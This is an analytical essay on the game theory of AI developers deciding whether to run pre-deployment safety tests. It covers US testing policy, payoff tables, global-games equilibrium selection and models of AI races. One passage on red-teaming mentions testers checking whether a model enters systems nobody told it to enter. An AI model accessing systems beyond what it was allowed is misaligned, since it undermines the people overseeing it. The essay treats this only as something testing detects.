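# Private signals, subsidies and pre-deployment safety testing among competing AI developers

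## The testing decision as a game between developers

Pre-deployment safety testing means testing a new AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and dealing with any faults found, before releasing it. The alternative, "skipping", is to release the model as it is. Several companies build the most capable models and compete for the same customers, so one company's decision about testing changes how much the others gain from testing. Game theory studies decisions that depend on each other in this way. Within it, the theory of global games covers situations where each player has its own imperfect evidence about circumstances they all share. The theory is best known for its applications to bank runs and currency attacks, and recent work derives the subsidy that would bring about the behaviour a regulator wants. No published paper seems to apply these results to AI testing, so any conclusion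 drawn from them about AI developers is an inference, and its reliability depends on how well their assumptions fit the industry.

### What testing involves and who does it

Testers begin with a list of things a model should not be able, or inclined, to do. They set it related tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or giving detailed help with a pathogen, and try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards, which the industry calls red-teaming. They also watch what the model does when it works alone, for instance whether it enters systems that nobody told it to enter. If they find a fault, the developer can retrain the model, add filters or restrict who may use it, and then the tests must be repeated. All this takes staff, computing power and time, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime.

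Developers run such tests themselves and sometimes let outsiders test too. How much the outsiders add is disputed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Government testers have also had some access. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements left out other leading developers and did not make the testing public.

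### What is voluntary and what is required in December 2026

US federal policy formally leaves the testing decision with the developer. The main text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, federal agencies build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.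 The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme could fall short if developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Several observers think the scheme is voluntary only in name. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but kept it unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees. The evidence for this view comes largely from events in June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and that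 OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action against Fable more narrowly, as a ban on its use by foreigners. Outsiders cannot easily tell where the threshold now lies, because it is classified and the NSA both sets and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for its lack of outside validation.

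A second set of commitments comes from the companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the president. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company is to

- run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
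- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any fault;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

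In December, the companies (the White House now lists SpaceX where the September reports have xAI) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four layers, as Webindia123 lists them, also do not include a promise to hold a model back until anyone has finished testing it, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model before auditing it.

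Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

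A regime like MONITOR's would move much of the decision to test from the developer to the regulator. Until then, developers keep a good part of it. Even if federal review has become licensing in practice, the order's benchmark measures cyber abilities. Each company still largely decides for itself whether to delay a release to check if the model helps with biological weapons or tends to deceive, and it takes into account what the other companies are doing.

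### Four developers

Suppose four developers each have a new model ready, and each must choose whether to test it or skip testing without knowing what the others will choose. The numbers below are illustrative and can be read as millions of dollars.

The danger, x, is the unknown state of the world. It is measured by the value of testing to a developer, before subtracting the cost of testing, in lawsuits, recalls and lost customers avoided. It is the same for all four developers and rises with the harm the models could do. It excludes harm to people who cannot make the developer pay, so a government may well want testing at levels of danger where developers would not test on their own.

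A test costs 10 directly. A developer that tests also loses 25 for each rival that skips, because that rival gets to customers first. A developer that skips gains 5 for each rival that tests, by getting to customers ahead of it. (Whether real competition between developers gives payoffs of this shape is a separate matter, and a contested one.) Let n be the number of rivals that test, from 0 to 3. The remaining 3 − n rivals skip, so the two payoffs are:

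Testing: x − 10 − 25(3 − n) = x − 85 + 25n

Skipping: 5n

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the net gain from testing:

**x − 85 + 20n**

Every further rival that tests raises this gain by 20, because the tester saves the 25 it would have lost to that rival but gives up the 5 it could have gained by skipping. Testing in this example is therefore what economists call a strategic complement, an action that becomes more attractive to one player as more of the others take it. An action that becomes less attractive is a strategic substitute. The table gives the net gain at five levels of danger.

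| Danger (x) | No rival tests | One rival tests | Two rivals test | Three rivals test | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −65 | −45 | −25 | −5 | all skip |
| 30 | −55 | −35 | −15 | +5 | all skip, or all test |
| 50 | −35 | −15 | +5 | +25 | all skip, or all test |
| 70 | −15 | +5 | +25 | +45 | all skip, or all test |
| 90 | +5 | +25 | +45 | +65 | all test |

An action is dominant when it is the best choice whatever the others do. At a danger of 20, every entry in the row is negative, so skipping is dominant. A developer would do better to skip even if it knew that all three rivals would test. The same holds whenever x is below 25, because the net gain from testing is only x − 25 even when all three rivals test. Testing is dominant above 85, where the net gain is positive even for a developer that tests alone. These two ranges are called the dominance regions, and within them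 a developer doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, from which no developer could gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. When the danger is below 25, the only equilibrium is for everyone to skip the test, and when it is above 85, the only equilibrium is for everyone to test. Between 25 and 85 there are multiple equilibria, including both of these. At a danger of 50, if all four developers test, each receives 50 − 10 = 40, and one that switched to skipping would receive 15, so nobody switches. If all four skip, each receives 0, and one that switched to testing would pay for the test, lose 25 to each of three rivals and end up at −35, so again nobody switches.

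A split between testing and skipping is not stable. With two developers testing and two skipping at a danger of 50, each tester has one testing rival and would gain 15 by giving up testing, while each skipper has two testing rivals and would gain 5 by starting. There is one more equilibrium, in which every developer tests with a probability that leaves the others indifferent. If each rival tests with probability p, a developer expects 3p of them to test, and its expected net gain from testing is x − 85 + 60p. This is zero when p = (85 − x)/60, or about 58% at a danger of 50. Developers are unlikely to settle there, because the slightest shift in what they expect of each other moves them towards all testing or all skipping. The formula also gives the minimum probability of testing that a developer must assign to each rival for testing to be worthwhile, which is about 92% at a danger of 30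 and 25% at 70.

When the danger x is above 10, all four developers prefer that everyone tests, since each then receives x − 10 instead of the nothing it would get if everyone skipped. Between 25 and 85, universal testing and universal skipping are both equilibria, so universal skipping is a coordination failure. The developers could move to universal testing without being paid if each were sure the others would test. Between 10 and 25, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. At a danger of 20, for example, universal testing would give each developer 10, but any one of them could get 15 by skipping while the others test. Reassurance can't solve this problem, so someone has to change the payoffs.

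### What each developer knows

The analysis so far assumes that x is common knowledge, meaning that every developer knows x, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on without end. If a government institute tells the four chief executives, all in one room, that the danger is 70, that figure becomes common knowledge. If it instead telephones each of them separately with the same figure and mentions no other calls, all four know that the danger is 70, but none knows that the others know. At 70, a developer gains from testing only if at least one rival also tests, and after the telephone call it has to allow for the possibility that its rivals believe the danger is 20 and will skip testing whatever the others do.

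Real developers do not learn x exactly. Each has a private signal, a noisy estimate of the danger that only it sees. If the true danger is 50, one developer might estimate 57 from its internal tests while a rival estimates 44. A public signal is a noisy estimate that every developer sees and knows the others see, such as a figure of 53 in a published government report. A public signal can be less accurate than a private one.

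Precision measures how accurate a signal is and equals one divided by the variance of the signal's error. Test results that typically miss by 5 (a standard deviation of 5, so a variance of 25) have a precision of 0.04. Doubling the typical miss to 10 lowers the precision to 0.01.

By this definition, much official testing yields private signals. Under the executive order, the government shares its classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and rivals learn nothing from a result shared only with the company concerned. They also learn nothing from the accord's outside auditors, who report to a committee of the company's board, unless the company chooses to publish the reports.

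A developer can therefore be uncertain about how dangerous the models are and about what its rivals will do. Economists call the second kind strategic uncertainty. More testing of the model reduces the first kind but does not necessarily reduce the second. If it were common knowledge among four developers that the danger was 50, each would still have to guess whether the others would test.

For any danger between 25 and 85, the payoffs in the example do not determine which equilibrium the developers will play, though private signals can, under the right conditions, leave only one equilibrium. The amount a regulator would have to pay to get all the developers to test depends heavily on which equilibrium they would otherwise play. At a danger of 50, the regulator need pay nothing if the developers already expect each other to test. If they expect each other to skip testing, the crude remedy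 is to make testing dominant, which takes a payment of more than 35 to each developer, or more than 140 in all.

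## Whether testing pays more when rivals test

In the four-developer example, each additional rival that tests raises a developer's net gain from testing by 20. The theory of global games requires this change to be positive. With other payoffs that look about as reasonable, it is zero or negative.

### The condition for strategic complements

Let a stand for what a tester loses to each rival that skips (25 in the example), and b for what a skipper gains on each rival that tests (5). If n of the three rivals test, testing is worth x − 10 − a(3 − n) to a developer and skipping is worth bn. The net gain from testing is therefore

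**x − 10 − 3a + (a − b)n**

Testing is a strategic complement when a, the loss from falling behind a rival that skips testing, is greater than b, the gain from getting ahead of a rival that tests. It is a strategic substitute when b is greater. If a equals b, n drops out of the formula, and a developer can decide whether to test without guessing what its rivals will do.

Competition for customers does not by itself make a greater than b. Suppose one developer tests, another skips testing, and some customers sign up with whichever releases first. Every dollar the tester loses then goes to the skipper, so a and b are equal. In the example, a exceeds b by 20, so 20 of the tester's loss leaves the industry. It might go to customers if the early developer has to offer steep discounts to lock them in before the tested model arrives. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of a or b for AI developers.

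The risk of a rival's accident doesn't by itself change a developer's incentive to test. If a rival's untested model causes a scandal that costs every developer 20, each developer loses 20 whether or not it tested its own model, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same logic to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A catastrophe that would harm both racers equally doesn't affect either one's decision about when to move.

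### A prize for the first to release

In a simple winner-take-all race, testing is a substitute, meaning that a developer has less reason to test when more of its rivals do. Suppose four developers compete for a prize V, such as a lasting lead in the market. The first to release wins the prize, developers that release at the same time share it equally, and testing delays release. If no rival tests, a developer gets V/4 by skipping testing and nothing by testing, so it loses V/4 if it tests. This loss rises to V/3 if one rival tests, because a developer that skips would share the prize with only two others, and to V/2 if two rivals test. If all three rivals test, a developer gets V by skipping and V/4 by testing, so the loss is 3V/4.

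The cost of testing rises with each rival that tests, the reverse of the original example. The table compares these two cases and two other choices of a and b, with a danger of 50 and a direct testing cost of 10. All figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | No rival tests | One rival tests | Two rivals test | Three rivals test | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 25, b = 5 | −35 | −15 | +5 | +25 | all skip, or all test |
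| a = 15, b = 15 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | all skip |
| a = 5, b = 25 | +25 | +5 | −15 | −35 | two test, two skip |
| Shared prize, V = 96 | +16 | +8 | −8 | −32 | two test, two skip |

With the shared prize, the two testers get 40 each and the two skippers get 48 each. If everyone tested, all four would get 64, but any one of them could then skip and take the whole 96, so reassuring a developer that the others will test encourages it to skip. The theorem that private signals leave a single equilibrium requires one developer's testing to encourage others to test, so it does not apply to the last two rows.

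It is uncertain how close the AI market comes to this. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why early release should benefit a developer: users' data improve its model, better models help it build the next one faster, and businesses find it costly to switch supplier. They also cite work arguing that the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get similar data or where learning soon levels off. These advantages don't imply that the first developer takes everything, but they do mean that the size of b, the gain from getting ahead of careful rivals, deserves as much attention as the fear of falling behind.

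### Learning from a rival's test or release

Published test results also weaken the case that tests are complements. If two models are similar, a developer can read about the faults that a rival found and check its own model for them. Suppose that, at a danger of 50, a developer that skips testing gets 40 of the 50 that its own test would have been worth from the first published report, and nothing from further reports. Once any rival tests, a developer then has 40 less to gain from testing, and the first row of the table becomes −35, −55, −35 and −15. Skipping is now dominant. Universal testing was an equilibrium while results stayed private, but it no longer is, because each developer would rather read a rival's report than run its own test.

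That is a deliberately strong case. A report helps a developer less if it appears after the developer has released its own model, since it can then only prompt a repair. Rivals also can't read unpublished reports, but they can see what happens to a model once it is on the market.

Choi and colleagues study this second kind of learning. Each of two firms either releases its model immediately or tests it for one period and releases it in the next if the test finds no problem. A firm that releases an unsafe model incurs a liability, while a firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. The firms don't see each other's test results, but they do see whether a released model turns out to be safe, which is evidence about their own model because the two are similar.

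With perfect tests, the game has the same three ranges as the example of four developers. Testing is dominant when the risk is high compared with the advantage of going first, releasing at once is dominant when the risk is comparatively low, and in between there are two equilibria. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both models are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Suppose also that the liability equals one period's monopoly profit, that both periods count equally, and that a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. In units of that profit, Choi and colleagues' formulas give each firm 0.2 if both test and 0.1 if both release at once. If only one tests, it gets 0.08 and the other gets 0.12. Each firm therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

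Testing decisions are complements because of how firms share losses. Releasing an untested model loses money on average in the first period. If two firms both do so, they split the market and therefore the expected loss. A firm that releases alone bears the whole loss, so it gains more from testing when its rival tests too.

Weaker tests can reverse the result. Suppose the test catches only 60% of unsafe models and the early firm keeps only 60% of the market. If the rival waits, releasing now earns 0.04 and waiting earns 0.008. If the rival releases, releasing too earns 0.1, but waiting to see what happens to the rival's model earns 0.16. One firm releases and the other waits, so the decisions are substitutes. Such free-riding requires similar models and tests that reveal less than a rival's experience does. Most large models now use similar methods, so whether firms free-ride depends largely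 on how good the tests are.

### Shared accidents, custom and tools

The strongest argument that rivals' tests are complements comes from the economics of security. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced interdependent security in 2003, using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still takes on bags transferred from airlines that don't, so its screening protects it better when the other airlines screen too.

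Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) turned this into a six-player laboratory game in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*. A player without protection has a 40% chance of a breach of its own, and each other unprotected player adds a 20% chance of passing one on. A breach costs 100 and protection costs 32. If nobody else protects, buying protection lowers a player's chance of loss from 80% to 67%, which isn't worth the price. If all five others protect, it lowers the chance from 40% to zero, which is worth the price. Groups in the experiment reached both the equilibrium where everyone protects and the one where nobody does.

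A player can lose the 100 only once, so protection helps only if no other player's breach has already caused that loss. Its value is therefore 40 multiplied by 0.8 for each other unprotected player. A scandal that simply adds to a developer's costs has no such effect, which is why it cancelled out earlier. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an accident so serious that governments shut the whole market. If each rival's untested model had a 20% chance of causing one, a test worth 50 to a developer when all its rivals test would be worth 40 if one rival skipped testing, 32 if two did and about 26 if three did. Each rival that tested would then add between 6 and 10 to the gain from testing, enough to make testing a complement even if a and b were equal. If the chance were 1%, each would add about half a unit.

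Customers and courts could also make testing more valuable when rivals test. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) starts from the fact that businesses which build on a model bear costs when it misbehaves, so its developer can charge more for a safer one. That makes testing more valuable to each developer, but it doesn't by itself make the value depend on rivals. It would if buyers compared suppliers. If three out of four developers test, the fourth stands out and its customers can switch to a tested model, which they couldn't do if no developer tested. Similarly, American courts often treat an industry's customary precautions as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a developer that skips a test all its rivals run would find a negligence case harder to defend. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to estimate their value in money.

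Shared tools matter less in the example. If every developer that tests adds to a common stock of test questions and software, testing gets cheaper as more developers test. But the direct cost of a test is only 10, so even free tests would add little more than 3 per rival. Tools that shortened the delay would matter more, because the delay lets rivals get ahead.

### What models of AI races assume

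In most formal models of AI races, players choose how much safety to give up for speed, whereas the developers in the example choose whether to test. The models still help show whether one player's caution encourages or discourages another's.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, introduced a model of AI races that later models followed. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team, so its performance is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest performance wins for certain. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

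When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount d, the follower can beat a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning is then worth about s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than d/e. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), the highest safety level at which the follower won't compete is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that safety level to 0.2. The teams' safety levels are complements while the leader's safety is above d/e, because a follower that wants to win has to match any cut the leader makes. Below d/e, the follower prefers to lose and stops matching. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same notion of enmity, and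 in its model each firm's safety cuts also encourage the others to cut.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their players are states, and a better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. How sharply it does so is the race's "decisiveness". If a state with safety level s wins with probability p against a rival with safety level t, its expected payoff is

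**ps + (1 − e)(1 − p)t**

Differentiating this payoff (with p given by their formula) shows that, when states know each other's capabilities, a state's best safety level rises with its rival's whenever that best level is strictly between 0 and 1. The two safety levels are therefore strategic complements. A more careful rival is slower, so the state is more likely to win and has more reason to keep its prize safe. The state also has less to fear from losing to a careful rival.

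The states' race is winner-take-all, like the shared prize of V, but the two give opposite answers because safety in the race is worth something only to the winner. A player therefore cares more about safety when a careful rival leaves the player a better chance of winning. In the shared-prize example, a test is worth x to a developer whether or not it wins anything. Losses from lawsuits and recalls grow with sales, so real testing probably has some features of both.

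The two papers also disagree about information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that players compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when they are private, except in highly decisive races. A race is most decisive when the best performer is certain to win. Both results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so neither applies directly to knowledge of how dangerous the models are.

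In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, all of them race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out. Caution is a complement among rivals. If one firm can convincingly commit to it, its competitors should slow down too, according to an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the first two authors' own school.

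*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that whether testing is worth more when rivals test can depend on the number of competitors. Each developer in the model chooses how much computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them. When one developer slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a developer keeps without it, where N is the number of developers. This condition always holds with two developers, but the prize must be more than three times that amount with three developers and more than eight times with four.

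When one developer slows down, the others' chances of winning improve. If those chances were well below half, a month's lead now changes them by more, which gives rivals a reason to speed up. But each rival is also more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. The second effect outweighs the first only when the prize is large. In Gan's baseline, with three developers and a prize multiple of exactly three, the two effects cancel, so a small slowdown by one developer leaves its rivals' speed unchanged. A larger one makes them slow down part of the way.

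*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preprint, studies two firms whose models become better and safer with time, while the first to release takes 70% of the market. Each firm wants to release just before the other, which moves the date forward from 2.40, the date a monopolist would choose, to 0.38. Qi has both firms release at 0.38. By the preprint's own formulas, however, a firm earns about 0.15 by sharing the market at that date and about 0.21 by letting its rival go first and following at 2.40, so one of them would rather wait. Early release is thus a complement only up to a point, beyond which a rival's earlier release gives a firm reason to wait.

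This also affects Qi's comparison of policies. Qi calculates that a tax equal to the harm a release does to society would close 54% of the gap in welfare between an unregulated race and the best outcome, and that a minimum quality standard would close all of it. The 54% figure assumes that both firms release early together, so it needs recalculating. The claim that the standard brings about the best release date is more likely to hold, because neither firm would gain by waiting beyond that date if earlier release were forbidden.

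Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern as in the example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, and the risk of disaster grows as their capabilities outrun safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current levels of capabilities and safety. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the firms hold back so that safety can keep up. In between, both are equilibria. But these firms observe and respond to each other over time, and the prospect of a rival's response can sustain restraint even where their choices would not be complements in a single decision. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while. A developer deciding on one release without knowing what the others will do has less reason to hold back.

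### What people and developers do

People in a race seem to copy each other's unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe choice in one round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next by about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who were behind also took more risks. The result about copying comes from exploratory analysis, because the experiment was designed to test the effect of the level of risk, where it found no difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The players may also have been retaliating, in which case their behaviour is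 little evidence about whether copying benefits a player.

Some developers base their safety policies partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reasoning resembles interdependent security, since a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. In February 2026, as Qi recounts, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

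The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to test models from months to days. Qi cites unnamed industry sources who said that models were released with little holding time and that employees who asked for delays were overruled. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks, and Qi takes this as confirmation that developers rush to match each other. But developers that buy similar chips and plan around the same calendar might release models at about the same time even without rushing to match each other.

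All this fits the view that developers' tests are complements, but most of it also fits a prisoner's dilemma. At a danger of 20 in the example, a developer skips testing whatever its rivals do, yet it still complains that testing alone is pointless and would welcome a rule that made everyone test. The support for slowing development that Fudenberg and Koh report from the heads of leading AI companies in September 2026 also fits both accounts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma view and argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Distinguishing the two accounts would require a case in which developers could see their rivals holding models back for testing and had to choose whether to do the same, with no penalty for skipping it.

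## How private signals leave a single equilibrium

If tests are complements, the four developers have two stable outcomes whenever the danger is between 25 and 85, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one they reach. This changes when each developer sees the danger only through its own slightly noisy signal. The result goes back to *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which covers games with two players and two actions. It proves that as the noise shrinks towards zero, repeatedly ruling out choices that could never be best leaves each player with a single course of action.

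### Elimination in a game for two players

Morris and Shin, in *Global Games* (2000), work through the simplest example. Each of two players either acts or does nothing. Doing nothing pays 0. Acting pays x if the other player acts and x − 1 if the other doesn't. If both players knew x exactly, acting would be dominant when x was above 1, and doing nothing would be dominant when x was below 0. For x between 0 and 1 there would be two stable equilibria, as there are for the developers.

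Now suppose that each player sees x plus a private, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that every value of x was equally likely beforehand (a flat prior). A player with a signal of s then expects x to be s on average. It also expects the other player's signal to be s on average, but with a larger standard deviation of about 0.354, because both players' errors contribute to the gap between the two signals.

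A player with a signal above 1 acts, whatever it thinks the other will do. What about a player with a signal of 0.9? It might turn out to be acting alone. But there is a 39% chance that the other player's signal is above 1, in which case the other certainly acts. The chance of acting alone is therefore at most 61%, and the expected payoff from acting is at least 0.9 − 0.61 = 0.29, so this player should act as well. The same reasoning covers every signal down to the point where s equals the highest possible chance of acting alone:

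**s = Φ((1 − s)/0.354)**

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The solution is about 0.755.

Each player can do this calculation for the other, so each knows that the other acts on any signal above 0.755. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.755 gives a new upper bound of 0.634, and further rounds give 0.571 and 0.538. The same argument, starting from 0, where doing nothing is dominant, gives lower bounds of 0.245, 0.366, 0.429 and 0.462. Both sets of bounds converge to 0.5, so the only strategy that survives every round is to act on a signal above 0.5 and do nothing below it.

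The four developers are playing the same game on a larger scale, with 25 in place of 0 and 85 in place of 1. The table compares the two, assuming that the developers' signals have a standard deviation of 5. (The developers' figures are illustrative, as before.)

| Round | Two players: act above | Two players: do nothing below | Developers: test above | Developers: skip below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
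| Start | 1 | 0 | 85 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.245 | 77.1 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 71.7 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 67.7 | 42.3 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 64.8 | 45.2 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 55 |

The dominance regions matter even to developers who are all sure that the danger lies outside them. Suppose that no signal is wrong by more than 1, and that one developer's signal is 60. It knows that the danger is at most 61 and that no rival's signal is above 62. But a rival with a signal of 62 couldn't rule out that another developer's signal is 64, and a developer with 64 couldn't rule out 66. After 13 such steps, the signal is 86, at which testing is dominant. So although every developer knows that the danger is below 85, this is not common knowledge, and the elimination can start at the highest signals and proceed downward. If the exact danger were common knowledge, this chain of reasoning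 couldn't start.

### What a developer at the threshold believes

We can find the limit of 55 more quickly by supposing that all four developers follow a threshold strategy, where each tests if its signal is above some level k and skips testing if it is below. For this to be an equilibrium, a developer whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent between testing and skipping, so we need to know how many rivals it expects will test.

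A rival tests if its signal is above k, which equals this developer's own signal. Each of the four signals is the same danger plus an error, so a rival's signal is higher exactly when its error is higher. With a flat prior, the developer's signal gives it no information about whether its own error is the highest, second highest, third highest or lowest of the four, so each rank has a probability of one in four. The developer therefore regards 0, 1, 2 and 3 testing rivals as equally likely. Morris and Shin call this uniform belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed treating events as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them.

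If n rivals test, the net gain from testing is x − 85 + 20n. At a signal of k, the four equally likely gains are k − 85, k − 65, k − 45 and k − 25, which average k − 55. Setting this average to zero gives a threshold of 55.

The chance that all three rivals test is one in four under the uniform belief, but would be one in eight if each rival decided by an independent coin toss. Rivals' signals tend to be high or low together because they measure the same danger. The distinction does not affect the threshold in the example, since every testing rival adds the same 20 and the average number of testing rivals is 1.5 under both beliefs. It would matter if the benefit of coordination came all at once. If a tester gained 60 when all three rivals tested and nothing extra otherwise, the threshold would be 70 under the uniform belief and 77.5 with independent coin tosses.

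### Dangerous models that still go untested

The theorem establishes that the developers follow one particular threshold rule. Under this rule, they skip testing when the danger is between 25 and 55, although universal testing would leave them all better off there and was an equilibrium when the danger was common knowledge. Morris and Shin draw the same conclusion from their own game, where the players act only when x is above 0.5, though both would be better off acting together at any x above 0.

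Private signals rule out universal skipping when the danger is between 55 and 85, so they encourage testing above the threshold of 55 but discourage it below. A government that wants models tested at a danger of 30 cannot rely on reassuring developers and would have to change their payoffs, for instance with a subsidy.

Because their signals differ, some developers may also test while others don't when the true danger is near the threshold of 55. If the signals have a standard deviation of 5 and the true danger is 60, each developer has an 84% chance of a signal above 55, so all four test only about half the time. If the true danger is 50, there is about an even chance that at least one tests, probably alone and at a loss.

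Telling each other what their tests had found may not help the developers avoid this. Morris and Shin consider announcements that nobody can verify. In their game, players can announce their signals honestly and then make the efficient choice in equilibrium if a player that does nothing doesn't gain when the other acts. The four developers don't meet this condition, because each rival that tests is worth 25 to a developer that tests and 5 to one that skips. Every developer would therefore like its rivals to think the danger is high, so they have little reason to believe its warnings. Morris and Shin add that repeated play and other institutions often let players do better than they would in the single equilibrium, and AI developers do face each other again with every new generation of models.

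### What the proof assumes

Oyama (2023), in *Global Games I*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the assumptions compactly. Translated to testing, they are:

- **Complements.** The gain from testing never falls when more rivals test.
- **Payoffs that rise with danger.** The gain never falls as the danger increases, and under the uniform belief it is zero at only one level of danger.
- **Dominance regions at both ends.** Skipping is best at very low danger and testing is best at very high danger, whatever the rivals do.
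- **Small noise or a flat prior.** Either the signals are accurate, or nobody had much idea of the danger before seeing them.

The assumption of complements may not hold for AI developers, but the proof needs somewhat less than the full assumption. Morris and Shin show that complementarity can fail to some extent at levels of danger away from the threshold. It has to hold at the threshold itself, because if one more rival's testing ever lowered the gain from testing there, some pattern of errors would leave no equilibrium in threshold strategies.

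A separate theorem covers substitutes, as in a race for a shared prize. Harrison's *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves that vanishing noise again selects one equilibrium if the players' payoffs differ in ways that everyone knows. The players then have different cutoffs, ordered by those differences. Applied to developers, this would mean that those with the most to gain from testing start testing at a lower level of danger, while the others free-ride until the danger is higher. The four developers in the example have identical payoffs, so Harrison's result wouldn't help them choose who tests.

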